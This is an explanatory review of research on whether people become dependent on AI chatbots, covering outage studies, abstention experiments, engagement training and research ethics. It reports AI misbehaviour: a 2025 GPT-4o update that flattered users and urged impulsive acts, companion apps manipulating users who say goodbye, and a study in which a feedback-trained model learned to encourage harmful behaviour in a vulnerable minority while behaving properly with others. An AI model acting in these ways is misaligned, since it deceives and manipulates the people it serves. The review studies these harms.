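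Studying disruptions can also fail to identify people who depend on chatbots without being attached to a particular model. In the Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support, users rarely complained of declining quality, perhaps because they found the next model just as comforting. Someone who needs reassurance from a chatbot every night, but doesn't mind which model provides it, might hardly notice GPT-4o's retirement. An outage of every model at once would affect that person far more.

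## Experiments that assign or withhold access

Outages rarely affect every model at once, but researchers can create nearly the same loss of access for individuals. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, using a browser extension that blocked more than thirty AI services for up to two weeks. Participants who lost access became slightly less lonely, which is hard to reconcile with the distress that followed disruptions of Replika and other companions.

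### What random assignment adds and gives up

In an experiment, a control group shows how people would have fared if they had kept access, which an outage study has to estimate. If people lose access at random, the two groups will on average be equally lonely, equally likely to have had a bad week, and alike in ways nobody thought to measure. Researchers can also question people who would never post on a forum, and can start before the loss. The loss can last for weeks, whereas most outages end within hours.

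An assigned break, however, lacks much of what makes an outage upsetting. Participants are paid, know when the break will end, and can finish a conversation first or arrange to see a friend during the break. Some may have wanted to cut down anyway and welcome the help.

People who know when they will lose access can also become distressed beforehand. In a month-long trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025), participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. As with TikTok's announced shutdown, the last days before the loss would make a poor baseline.

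A warning can also reduce feelings of loss. *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found this among 26 people who interacted with an AI companion in an immersive setting. The difference was clearest for sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that remained after statistical adjustment, which is a large effect.

The warning also seemed to help most among people with strong parasocial feelings, meaning a one-sided sense of relationship with the companion. It reduced their loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the others. But splitting 26 people by warning and by strength of feeling leaves six or seven in each group, so the difference is very uncertain. Losing a companion supplied for an experiment is also much less serious than losing a partner of several years.

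### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. Between May and July 2026, 306 of them, chosen at random, gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the other 319 gave them up for one day. Because both groups abstained, they were less likely to answer differently just because they had guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

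Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. A change of that size would make a person in the middle of the sample less lonely than about 54 percent of it. Two weeks after the study, when participants could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. Given the wide margins of error, the effect may not have grown, but it had not obviously faded.

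The 14-day group also reported more in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10), without a significant change in working time. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. But only 7.7 percent of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in place of AI, and 42 percent described little or no change in social life. The average increases may therefore come from a minority whose habits changed a lot.

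Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state, either during the two weeks or afterwards. The follow-up estimate was an improvement of 0.08 standard deviations, and its p-value of 0.29 implies a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.22. The study could easily have missed a small improvement or decline in mood.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because ChatGPT had become part of more of their routines. Daily minutes of use did not predict how much people benefited. However, people were not randomly assigned to open accounts early, and early adopters may differ in age, work or the number of people around them. Outage studies that look for stronger reactions in heavier users should also record how long each person has used the service, since daily minutes alone might not identify the users whose lives had changed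 most.

The study's main weakness is uneven dropout. About 86 percent of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the control group, perhaps because the first group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the second $5.71. If the more contented people in the control group dropped out, those who remained would look lonelier and the benefit of abstaining would look too large. Weighting the answers for dropout gave similar results, but weighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured. Among those who finished, 19 percent of the 14-day group had used AI when they were supposed to abstain, which probably made the estimated effect smaller.

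### Who would give up a companion for $40?

To join the study, people had to be willing to abstain from AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who would refuse $500 to spend a week without their AI companion, and a study of dependence needs such people. Participants used AI mostly for practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84 percent of them, a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2 percent of the topics in the conversations they shared.

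A few dependent users may still have joined, but the average would hide them. If 3 percent of the participants became lonelier by a full standard deviation, the other 97 percent would need to improve by only 0.13 to produce the same overall result:

$$0.03 \times 1 + 0.97 \times (-0.13) \approx -0.10.$$

The experiment provides decent evidence that ordinary ChatGPT users can become a little less lonely without it, but almost no evidence about people who depend on a chatbot for company.

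Experiments on social media have the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Fewer than one percent of those invited completed the experiment, mostly because few people click on such invitations, but the design also excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to stay off.

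Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the project's many outcomes. The average psychological intervention in one large review improved well-being by 0.27. Facebook's effect was clear only because the sample was so large, and Zhao and colleagues would probably have missed a mood change that small. Heavier users of Facebook and Instagram didn't benefit significantly more than lighter ones, which fits the finding that daily minutes on ChatGPT made no difference.

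Phone tracking showed that people who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes less a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram moved essentially all of that time to other apps, so if their mood improved, extra time with friends was probably not the reason. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), an earlier experiment, found that four weeks without Facebook led people to socialise more with family and friends, but also to watch more television alone. The effect of losing a chatbot may likewise depend on what people do instead. Zhao and colleagues blocked the obvious substitutes, but a Replika user can open ChatGPT during an outage.

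### The first few days

Averages over several weeks can hide negative effects in the first few days. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* reviews earlier studies in which people who abstained for two days to a week felt more bored, lonely or disconnected. In one of these studies, cravings increased during a week of abstention and about 60 percent of participants lapsed at least once. But participants in the paper's own experiment showed no increase in the desire to use the sites, so craving is not inevitable even in the first week.

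The closest evidence for chatbots comes from *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, which followed ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, through four working days without AI. They wrote 200 diary entries, at least five each per day, and then gave interviews. They found the days frustrating and often misjudged how long a task would take. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again. Others lowered their standards, and one decided her emails to her professor didn't need perfect English.

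Asking other people for help felt like imposing on them. One student feared being taken for a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks others what he could easily look up. Yet during the same four days, some participants found people more helpful than the chatbot once they asked, and several felt their work was more their own.

The study screened for practical but not emotional dependence, so it can't show how people cope without a confidant. Even so, one participant said that she would not have joined the four-day study if she had had a coding assignment that week. People who need reassurance every night could similarly stay out of a two-week study.

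### Giving people a chatbot instead of taking one away

Researchers can also assign people to use a chatbot and watch for dependence to develop. In a four-week trial with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of communicating (text, a formal voice or a lively, emotional voice) with a type of conversation (any topic, personal subjects or impersonal ones).

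Participants rated five statements about emotional dependence from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). One was that they could not bear to lose access to the chatbot, and another was that they felt an unbearable emptiness when it distanced itself. A separate scale for problematic use covered anxiety or irritability when they couldn't reach the chatbot. Emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 after the first week, so most people were close to the minimum. They also still had access to ChatGPT, so their answers about losing it were predictions.

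People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial more emotionally dependent, lonelier and less sociable, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. This result sounds the most alarming, but the trial did not randomly assign how long people talked. They chose for themselves, averaging between 1 and 28 minutes a day, so people who were becoming lonelier anyway may have talked for longer.

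The comparisons between groups are stronger, but also not purely random. With daily time held constant, people who used the lively voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than those who used text, and people who used the formal voice scored 0.07 lower. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones led to emotional dependence scores 0.06 points lower but slightly more loneliness.

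Holding time constant causes a problem, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the lively voice. Among people who each spent six minutes a day, the voice users were therefore fairly typical, but the text users were unusually keen and might have been more dependent whichever chatbot they were given. A simpler analysis would compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of how long they used it. This would probably make voice look less favourable, because voice led to longer use, and longer use was associated with more dependence.

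Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the final sample, and those who found the chatbot useless or upsetting may have left early. Fang and colleagues also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall effect of Replika on loneliness or social health. Four weeks later, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

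A sample of 183 is too small to rule out effects like the one Zhao and colleagues found, but the result makes it unlikely that three weeks with a companion leaves the average person strongly dependent. People who download Replika on their own may react differently from people researchers pay to try it, and dependence may take years to develop. For established users, taking access away is a more relevant test than giving access to new users.

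### Why sudden loss and long abstention seem to disagree

The findings conflict less when each outcome is considered separately. Do and colleagues found more anxious and stressed language after companion disruptions, but their average estimate for loneliness was too uncertain to report. Zhao and colleagues found less loneliness and no clear change in emotional state. A person could easily be both more irritable and less lonely without a chatbot.

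Timing could account for much of the rest. In the ChatGPT experiment, the difference in daily social contact between the two groups widened by about 0.014 standard deviations a day. If it grew steadily around its average of 0.15, it was about 0.06 on the first day and 0.24 on the fourteenth, so an outage would end before most of the benefit arrived. Suppose that losing access changes someone's loneliness score after $t$ days by

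$$L(t) = 5 \times 0.5^{\,t} - 0.4\,t.$$

The first term is an initial 5-point rise in loneliness that halves every day, and the second is a gradual fall from seeing more people. The person's loneliness returns to normal during the third day and stays below normal after that. For this same person, an outage study would correctly find harm, and a two-week trial would correctly find an average improvement of 2.6 points.

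The existing experiments are poorly designed to detect such a shock. Allcott and colleagues had both groups leave the platform in the first week, and their final survey asked about the previous four weeks, long after the first days. If the control group in the ChatGPT experiment also gave up AI on the first day, comparing the two groups can't show what that day was like either.

The people affected also differ, since an outage or closure includes those who would refuse $40 a week to stop using their companion. Even the same person may react differently depending on whether he agreed to stop. A man who decides to take two weeks off can be proud of each day he completes, but a server fault that imposes the same break only inconveniences him. He can also look forward to the end of a planned break, whereas Soulmate users knew that their companions were not coming back.

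The difference between practical and emotional use is the explanation with the most direct support. Without ChatGPT, someone who needs a recipe has to ask another person, and the conversation may be pleasant. Someone who uses a chatbot because they have nobody to talk to also needs people when it is unavailable, but has none to turn to. Others who use it for company might call a friend they had been neglecting and benefit more than any practical user. Zhao and colleagues had too few social users to show which reaction is more common.

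### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would include people who use a chatbot mainly for company and people who use it mainly for work. Before the experiment, participants would state the lowest payment they would accept for two weeks without access and whether they would like a break from the chatbot. The researchers would pay everyone enough to keep the reluctant ones in the study. Participants would agree that their access might stop at some point in the next two months, and that they could have it back at any time by asking.

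Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four groups. One would keep access to their AI companion throughout, one would lose it without warning for a day, one would lose it without warning for two weeks, and one would lose it for two weeks after a week's notice. Everyone would report their mood several times a day, starting before the notice, and their loneliness once a day. De Hesselle and Montag (2024), in *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being*, used a similar schedule, with daily questions about loneliness for 14 days and a follow-up two weeks later.

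| Explanation | What the experiment would find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Short run against long run | The same people feel worse than the control group in the first days and less lonely by the second week |
| Different people | Those who asked for a high payment do worse than those who would have stopped for $40, whatever they use the chatbot for |
| Choice and warning | People with notice have an easier start, and people who wanted a break do better than those who did not |
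| Practical against emotional use | Practical users see more of other people and become less lonely, while companion users improve less or get worse |

More than one of these could be true, and finding out which would take a large experiment. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two equal groups, with the usual 80 percent chance of finding it if it exists, takes about 1,570 people per group. If loneliness before the study correlates at 0.8 with loneliness afterwards, adjusting for it reduces this to about 560 per group. Testing whether the effect differs by 0.1 standard deviations between companion users and practical users would then take about 4,500 people in total, four times as many. A smaller experiment would be enough if companion users reacted much more strongly, as they should if they depend on the service.

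Some participants would ask for their companion back, perhaps on the first night. That would weaken the two-week comparison, because the people who suffered most would be without their companion for the shortest time. The researchers should keep questioning them and count them in their original groups. They should also record when each request came and how the person had felt in the hours before it. Giving up a large payment to get a companion back is stronger evidence of dependence than agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire.

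## Whether training for engagement causes dependence

A person who gives up a large payment to get a companion back probably depends on it, but that choice doesn't show how the dependence began. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking by any means, and that this design "creates growing reliance" on the chatbot. A private lawsuit, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that the company "deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence". Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to increase engagement and build dependency.

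These are allegations, and Florida says that it relies on "information and belief" for everything except the defendants' public statements.

### What an outage leaves out

The claim is that several steps lead from training to dependence. A company trains its model on engagement signals, such as whether users reply or come back the next day. The training changes how the model behaves, people use it more, and some of them come to depend on it and suffer when they lose access. An outage study measures only the last step, the suffering after users lose access.

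Suppose that outages raise the distress share by 5 points among the users of two companions. The maker of one has trained it for years to prolong conversations, and people who began as casual users now can't sleep without it. The maker of the other never trained it on engagement signals but advertised to the recently bereaved, many of whom were desperate for company before they signed up. The outage data would look the same. Measuring the distress more carefully wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both groups are dependent.

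A company's intentions don't show whether its training caused dependence. Rewarding replies that people liked could cause dependence by accident, and a company that tried to cause it could fail. Researchers need to know what the training rewarded and how users changed afterwards. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that companies should be accountable for foreseeable effects even if they didn't intend them.

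### Comparing outages before and after a training change

An outage study can provide stronger evidence if a service has outages both before and after it changes its training. If the new training made users more dependent, later outages should hurt them more. But later outages might also hurt more because chatbots in general had become better company, so the researcher needs to compare the service with another that had outages in both periods and did not change its training.

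The calculation is another difference-in-differences, except that each number in it is the estimated effect of an outage instead of a distress share:

$$\hat\theta = (\hat\tau_{A,1} - \hat\tau_{A,0}) - (\hat\tau_{C,1} - \hat\tau_{C,0})$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the effect of an outage, $A$ is the service that changed its training and $C$ is the one that did not. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the change. Suppose that the effect grows from 2 to 5 points in the changed service and from 2 to 3 points in the other. Then

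$$\hat\theta = (5 - 2) - (3 - 2) = 2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The outages should be similar in length and time of day. The researcher should also leave out outages in the first weeks after the change, when some users may be grieving for the old model and dependence on the new one has had little time to form.

Random error is a bigger problem here than in an ordinary outage study, because the calculation combines four noisy estimates. If each has a standard error of 1 point, the result has a standard error of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$ points, which is as large as the effect. For forums with 100 posts an hour, as in the earlier examples, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point effect would require about 36 two-hour outages per service in each period, or 144 in all. Few companion services will ever have that many outages.

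### Other ways to get the same two points

Even a precise estimate of 2 points could have nothing to do with training. The most likely alternative is a change in who uses the service. Suppose that an outage raises the distress share by 11 points among people who use a companion for emotional support and by 1 point among everyone else. If support users make up 10 percent of a service, the average effect is

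$$0.1 \times 11 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2 \text{ points.}$$

If their share grows to 40 percent, the average effect is 5 points. At the comparison service, growth from 10 to 20 percent would raise the average effect from 2 to 3 points. The estimate is again 2 points, even if no user reacts more strongly than before.

Some of those extra support users might be existing customers who used to chat for fun, as the training hypothesis predicts. To separate them from newcomers, the researcher can follow only people who joined before the change. But if casual users dislike the new model and leave, the average reaction among those who remain will rise, so the researcher also has to track those who quit.

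Marketing can change the user base too. An app that starts advertising itself as a partner instead of a writing aid will attract lonelier people. The advertising may also change how existing users think about their companion, and following only those users would not remove that effect. Comparing countries where the campaign ran with countries where it didn't would help, if the company introduced the new model in all of them.

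New memory features often arrive with new training. Florida alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT's memory drew users "further and further into engagement", but memory could make outages more upsetting without any engagement training, because a user with two years of saved history has more to lose if the company deletes it. In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could draw on earlier chats and found that this made little difference to attachment. However, those participants had built up a month of history at most, and they had no reason to fear losing it.

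If only one service changed its training, anything else that happened to that service could explain the result. Outages at Character.AI after 12 October 2026 were probably more upsetting than earlier ones because the company had just filed for bankruptcy. A placebo test on services that kept their old training would show how often outage effects diverge by 2 points without a change in training. But with nine such services, the p-value can't be lower than 1/10, even if the changed service has the largest increase. The evidence would be much stronger if several services changed their training at different times.

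### What companies have rewarded

There is good evidence that companies optimize for engagement, partly because some have published their methods. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), an early example, describes experiments on the companion app Chai. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a second, smaller model picked the one to send. The smaller model had learned from past conversations to predict which replies users would respond well to. The chatbot was not retrained, so this was selection for engagement more than training, but it favored the same kinds of replies that training would.

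In a 30-day trial, Chai randomly assigned new users to an unfiltered chatbot or to one of three versions of the selecting model. The table gives the changes relative to the unfiltered chatbot.

| What the selecting model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
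| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would normally still be active after a month, a 30.3 percent rise means about 13 would be.

Irvine and colleagues found that choosing replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most but did the least for retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations but brought many more people back. "Engagement" can therefore mean quite different goals, one of which amounts to annoying users less. The study didn't measure wellbeing or dependence, so it can't show which goal, if any, is harmful.

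Meta has since done this on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Most of the reward came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but only to choose training examples. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long randomized tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much active users engaged with them.

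The share of the model's replies with a positive tone also rose from about 45 to 60 percent over the 15 versions, and fewer replies lectured the user. Some of the growth in use had other causes, such as letting the characters send pictures, which raised engagement by itself. Optimizing harder for the reward backfired once, when version 12 scored unusually well on predicted engagement but active users engaged with it 2.9 percent less than with its predecessor.

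Randomized tests of this kind are strong evidence that optimizing for engagement can increase use, at least for a week at Meta and a month at Chai. Nie and colleagues track engagement, safety violations and needless refusals, but they published no measure of dependence.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI rewards answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The list is not complete, but it doesn't mention time spent, which supports those who deny that chatbots are trained to maximize it. However, OpenAI also looks at "usage patterns" when it tests a new model on a small number of users before launch. A company that never rewarded use in training could still end up with more engaging models by releasing the candidates that people used most.

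Internal documents could show whether that happened. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York's attorney general has subpoenaed records on subjects including user engagement and retention. Minutes of meetings about launch decisions may reveal more than the training code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions two days later, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

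The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, may have combined to weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Users in the small test before launch had seemed to like the model, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

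Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI designed this flattery to draw people into ever deeper conversations. OpenAI's account suggests it was an accident, which fits better with the quick reversal. Either way, the episode is evidence that rewarding approval can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer's tests miss, although OpenAI can't say how much of the change came from the ratings.

The update's reversal makes it useful as a natural experiment, but it was too short to be a good test of dependence. If outages had become more upsetting when the flattering model arrived and less so when it left, a change in marketing or in the user base would be an unlikely explanation, because neither would reverse within a week. But a long outage would have had to occur during the few days the update lasted, and hardly anyone becomes dependent that fast. A similar update withdrawn after six months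 would give researchers much better evidence, though it would also harm users far more if training for engagement does cause dependence.

### How approval can lead to manipulation

Simulations can isolate the effect of user ratings, which the GPT-4o update could not. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the users wanted a therapist's approval for things like drug use or theft. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage whichever behaviour earned a good rating.

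In another version, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise and encourage them while still behaving properly with the other 98 percent. The trained model often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. These users were easier to recognise than they would be in real life, because descriptions written for the experiment implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The study involved no real people, so it can't show that such training makes anyone dependent.

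It does suggest that training could harm mainly a small minority of users, and an average would hide that harm. If distress during an outage rose by 50 points among 2 percent of users and didn't change among the rest, the average would rise by only 1 point, so researchers should also count how many people react very strongly. The people most affected may also have been vulnerable already, in which case loneliness and training would both be causes.

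Real companion apps already behave in ways that seem designed to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a language model pose as a user, chat briefly with a companion, and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each of six apps and identified six manipulative tactics. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them, pressed the user with questions, or ignored the goodbye and kept talking.

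Engagement training is one possible source of manipulative replies to farewells. A model could also have learned them from romantic fiction, where lovers often resist parting, or a character's creator might have asked for a clingy partner. A company could test this cheaply by sending the same farewells to its model before and after engagement training. If manipulative replies became more common, and the character's instructions had not changed, the training would be responsible.

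### From a warmer chatbot to attachment

The best experimental evidence on attachment comes from Kirk and colleagues, who changed a model's behaviour directly instead of training it for engagement. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and interest in the person's life. They could then turn this behaviour up or down:

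$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity as it writes, $v$ is the relationship-seeking direction and $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the model was very warm, at $\lambda = -1$ it was cold and formal, and at $\lambda = 0$ it behaved normally. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

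People who used a warm model were 6.0 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who used a cold one. They also felt 10.3 points better understood and were 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. People found the warm model more engaging too, but the difference shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth.

Attachment was strongest at a moderate dose, $\lambda = 0.5$, which people also found most engaging. A company that tuned a model to be as engaging as possible could therefore maximize attachment without intending to. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about $\lambda = 0.28$. A company that judged its models by first impressions would also overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model after a month.

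Kirk and colleagues describe 23 percent of participants as showing signals of dependency, because their sadness at parting from the model grew over the month while their liking for it fell. That percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because sadness grew in 68 percent of participants and liking fell in 41 percent, so about 28 percent would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. For every 23 people, a warm model produced this pattern in about one more person than a cold model did, although the p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which is a lenient standard.

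Sadness at the end of a chat is also closer to attachment than to dependence, and nobody checked how participants coped after the trial ended. When offered the chance to say a last goodbye to the model, 44 percent took it, but overall those with a warm model were no more likely to do so than those with a cold one. The warm model also had no measurable effect on emotional health (an estimate of 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05).

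Everyone in the trial had the same schedule of short conversations, so the results also suggest that attachment can grow without greater use. Engagement training might therefore make people more attached in two ways, by changing how the companion behaves and by getting them to spend more time with it. The evidence for the second is poor. Fang and colleagues found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended up more dependent, but those people had chosen how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused the dependence.

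In Chai's experiments, Irvine and colleagues found that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3 percent, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6 percent. To isolate the effect of time spent with a companion, a company could randomly give some users a slightly slower one with the same personality. If those users became less dependent, time spent would probably be part of the cause. The experiment would need an enormous number of people because the effect on use is so small. Some users might also take the pause as coldness or careful thought.

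### The case that engagement reflects benefit

People return to things that help them, so higher engagement may simply mean that a model has improved. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a live experiment consistent with this. It compared a chatbot trained on signals from users' behaviour with the existing version, in two groups of about 6,700 users over three weeks. The share of users who came back within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, but total conversation time did not change. If the new chatbot had made users dependent, their conversation time would probably have risen too.

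That result doesn't rule out dependence, since a person can depend on two minutes of reassurance every night. Usage figures alone can't show whether training has made a companion more valuable or only more tempting. Failed attempts to cut down would point to temptation, while better sleep or more contact with friends would point to value.

Another objection is that people also become attached to general assistants that aren't sold as companions. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional dependence can grow out of ordinary use. For example, someone asks ChatGPT for help with a difficult email, mentions the argument behind it, gets a kinder answer than expected and comes back the next time something goes wrong. Because human support is less predictable, they gradually turn to the chatbot first. Any capable model that is available at any hour could have this effect,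 regardless of what its developers trained it to do.

This is a good reason to doubt that dependence requires engagement training, but a weaker reason to doubt that such training makes dependence more common, because general assistants have also learned from users' approval. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* itself argues that companies' incentive to increase time spent, messages and return visits strengthens the process. *Engagement-Optimized Care* calls attachment a predictable consequence of optimizing for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement, but these three things have different implications. Kirk and colleagues have shown that warmth increases attachment. Responsiveness is much of what makes a chatbot useful, and nobody has yet shown what rewarding continued engagement adds to the other two.

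Training for engagement probably makes some users more attached, because it increases use and can favour the warm behaviour that increased attachment in the British trial. But the studies involved different models and different people, and combining their results assumes that the same users are affected at every stage. Training might increase use mostly among people who are enjoying a story, while dependence forms in a few lonely users who would have talked for three hours a night to any version of the model.

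### A test that companies could run

A company could settle much of this by extending the experiments it already runs. Meta typically gives a new model to 10 percent of its traffic and keeps another 10 percent on the old one for a week. If a companion service kept such groups separate for six months, a server fault would eventually cut off both groups at once. The groups would have the same prices, advertisements and memory features, and the company would have assigned the models at random. Researchers could compare the groups' reactions without needing another service as a control.

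Three groups would be better than two. The first would use a model trained on engagement signals, the second would use the same model without that training, and the third would use a model trained on whether people said, weeks later, that their conversations had done them good. Including the third group would show whether people miss any improved companion more, or only one trained for engagement. Before the experiment began, the company would need to give someone outside the firm a record of every reward signal and its weight, so that others could later check what "trained for engagement" had meant.

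The researchers would measure mood, sleep, social contact and attempts to cut down on companion use during ordinary weeks, then measure mood again during outages. The results taken together matter more than any single one.

| Engagement-trained group in ordinary weeks | The same group in outages | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More use, better mood, no more attempts to cut down | Slightly more disappointed | The companion has become more valuable |
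| More use, more failed attempts to cut down, less sleep | Much more distressed | The training has increased dependence |
| More use, nothing else different | No more distressed | The training has added time but not dependence |

The comparison should include everyone originally assigned to each model, even those who have since left the service. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people, and after six months 300 still use the ordinary model and 390 still use the engagement-trained one. If an outage badly upsets 30 people in the first group and 39 in the second, the rate among current users is 10 percent in both, and the training seems to make no difference. But out of the original 1,000 in each group, the training has led to nine more people being badly upset. Without the training, those nine might have stopped using the app and never noticed the outage.

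Detecting a difference between 3.0 and 3.9 percent would take about 6,400 people in each group. Most academic studies are far smaller, but Chai was already using groups of 10,000 in 2023. Recruiting volunteers and assigning them to rival products is a poor substitute. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up a 2024 experiment in which 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations over five weeks. Its survey covers both dependence and problematic use. Following up with participants later is the right idea, but 89 people make only about 22 per product, and the products differ in far more than how their makers trained them.

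## Ethical limits of studying people cut off from a companion

The main moral argument for natural experiments is that people would have lost access anyway, so comparing users after a server fault adds nothing to their distress and may spare others a worse loss. But a researcher who didn't cause an outage can still expose someone by quoting a post, or upset them further by sending a questionnaire at midnight. The argument no longer applies if a company switches the service off to watch the reaction, because the company has then caused the loss.

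### Old public posts

Do and colleagues studied lasting changes to companion services by analysing millions of Reddit posts, without contacting anyone. They reported daily figures for whole communities and printed no usernames, post identifiers or timestamps. National guidelines did not require a formal ethics review. But they acknowledge that people who post in communities centred on grief or crisis may not have expected researchers to collect their words, and that public availability alone "does not fully resolve this concern".

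There is a good case that these safeguards are enough. A daily percentage can hardly embarrass anyone, researchers could not ask permission from everyone who wrote the millions of posts, and the findings may persuade companies to treat users better. But to calculate an average, the software first had to label each post for signs of suicidal thoughts. A researcher who stores those labels with the posts has a list of apparently suicidal people, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

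An outage study also can't copy all of these safeguards. Its readers need to know which service failed and when. Anyone with that information can open the forum and read the few hundred posts from that evening, so even a reworded quotation would be easy to trace.

Rewording quotes often fails to hide their sources, even in easier conditions than these. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) searched for the original posts behind 22 research reports. He found 38 of the 41 sources in three reports with verbatim quotes, and at least one source in 11 of the 19 reports with supposedly reworded quotes. In one of those 11, the only change to a 20-word phrase was an added adjective. Methods that worked included rephrasing thoroughly, drawing on a dozen or more forums, and searching for the reworded text before publication.

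Poonsiriwong and colleagues, whose study a review board exempted, removed the names of users and companions but printed grieving users' exact words. Such quotations convey a loss better than percentages do. But someone who searches for a quoted sentence may find the user's whole posting history, and a spouse might recognise the story without searching. Pseudonyms also protect people less than they used to. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models can sometimes identify the person behind a pseudonymous account from its text alone, though many of their test accounts were easier to identify than most accounts. Researchers studying outages should quote only people who have given permission and describe other reactions in general terms.

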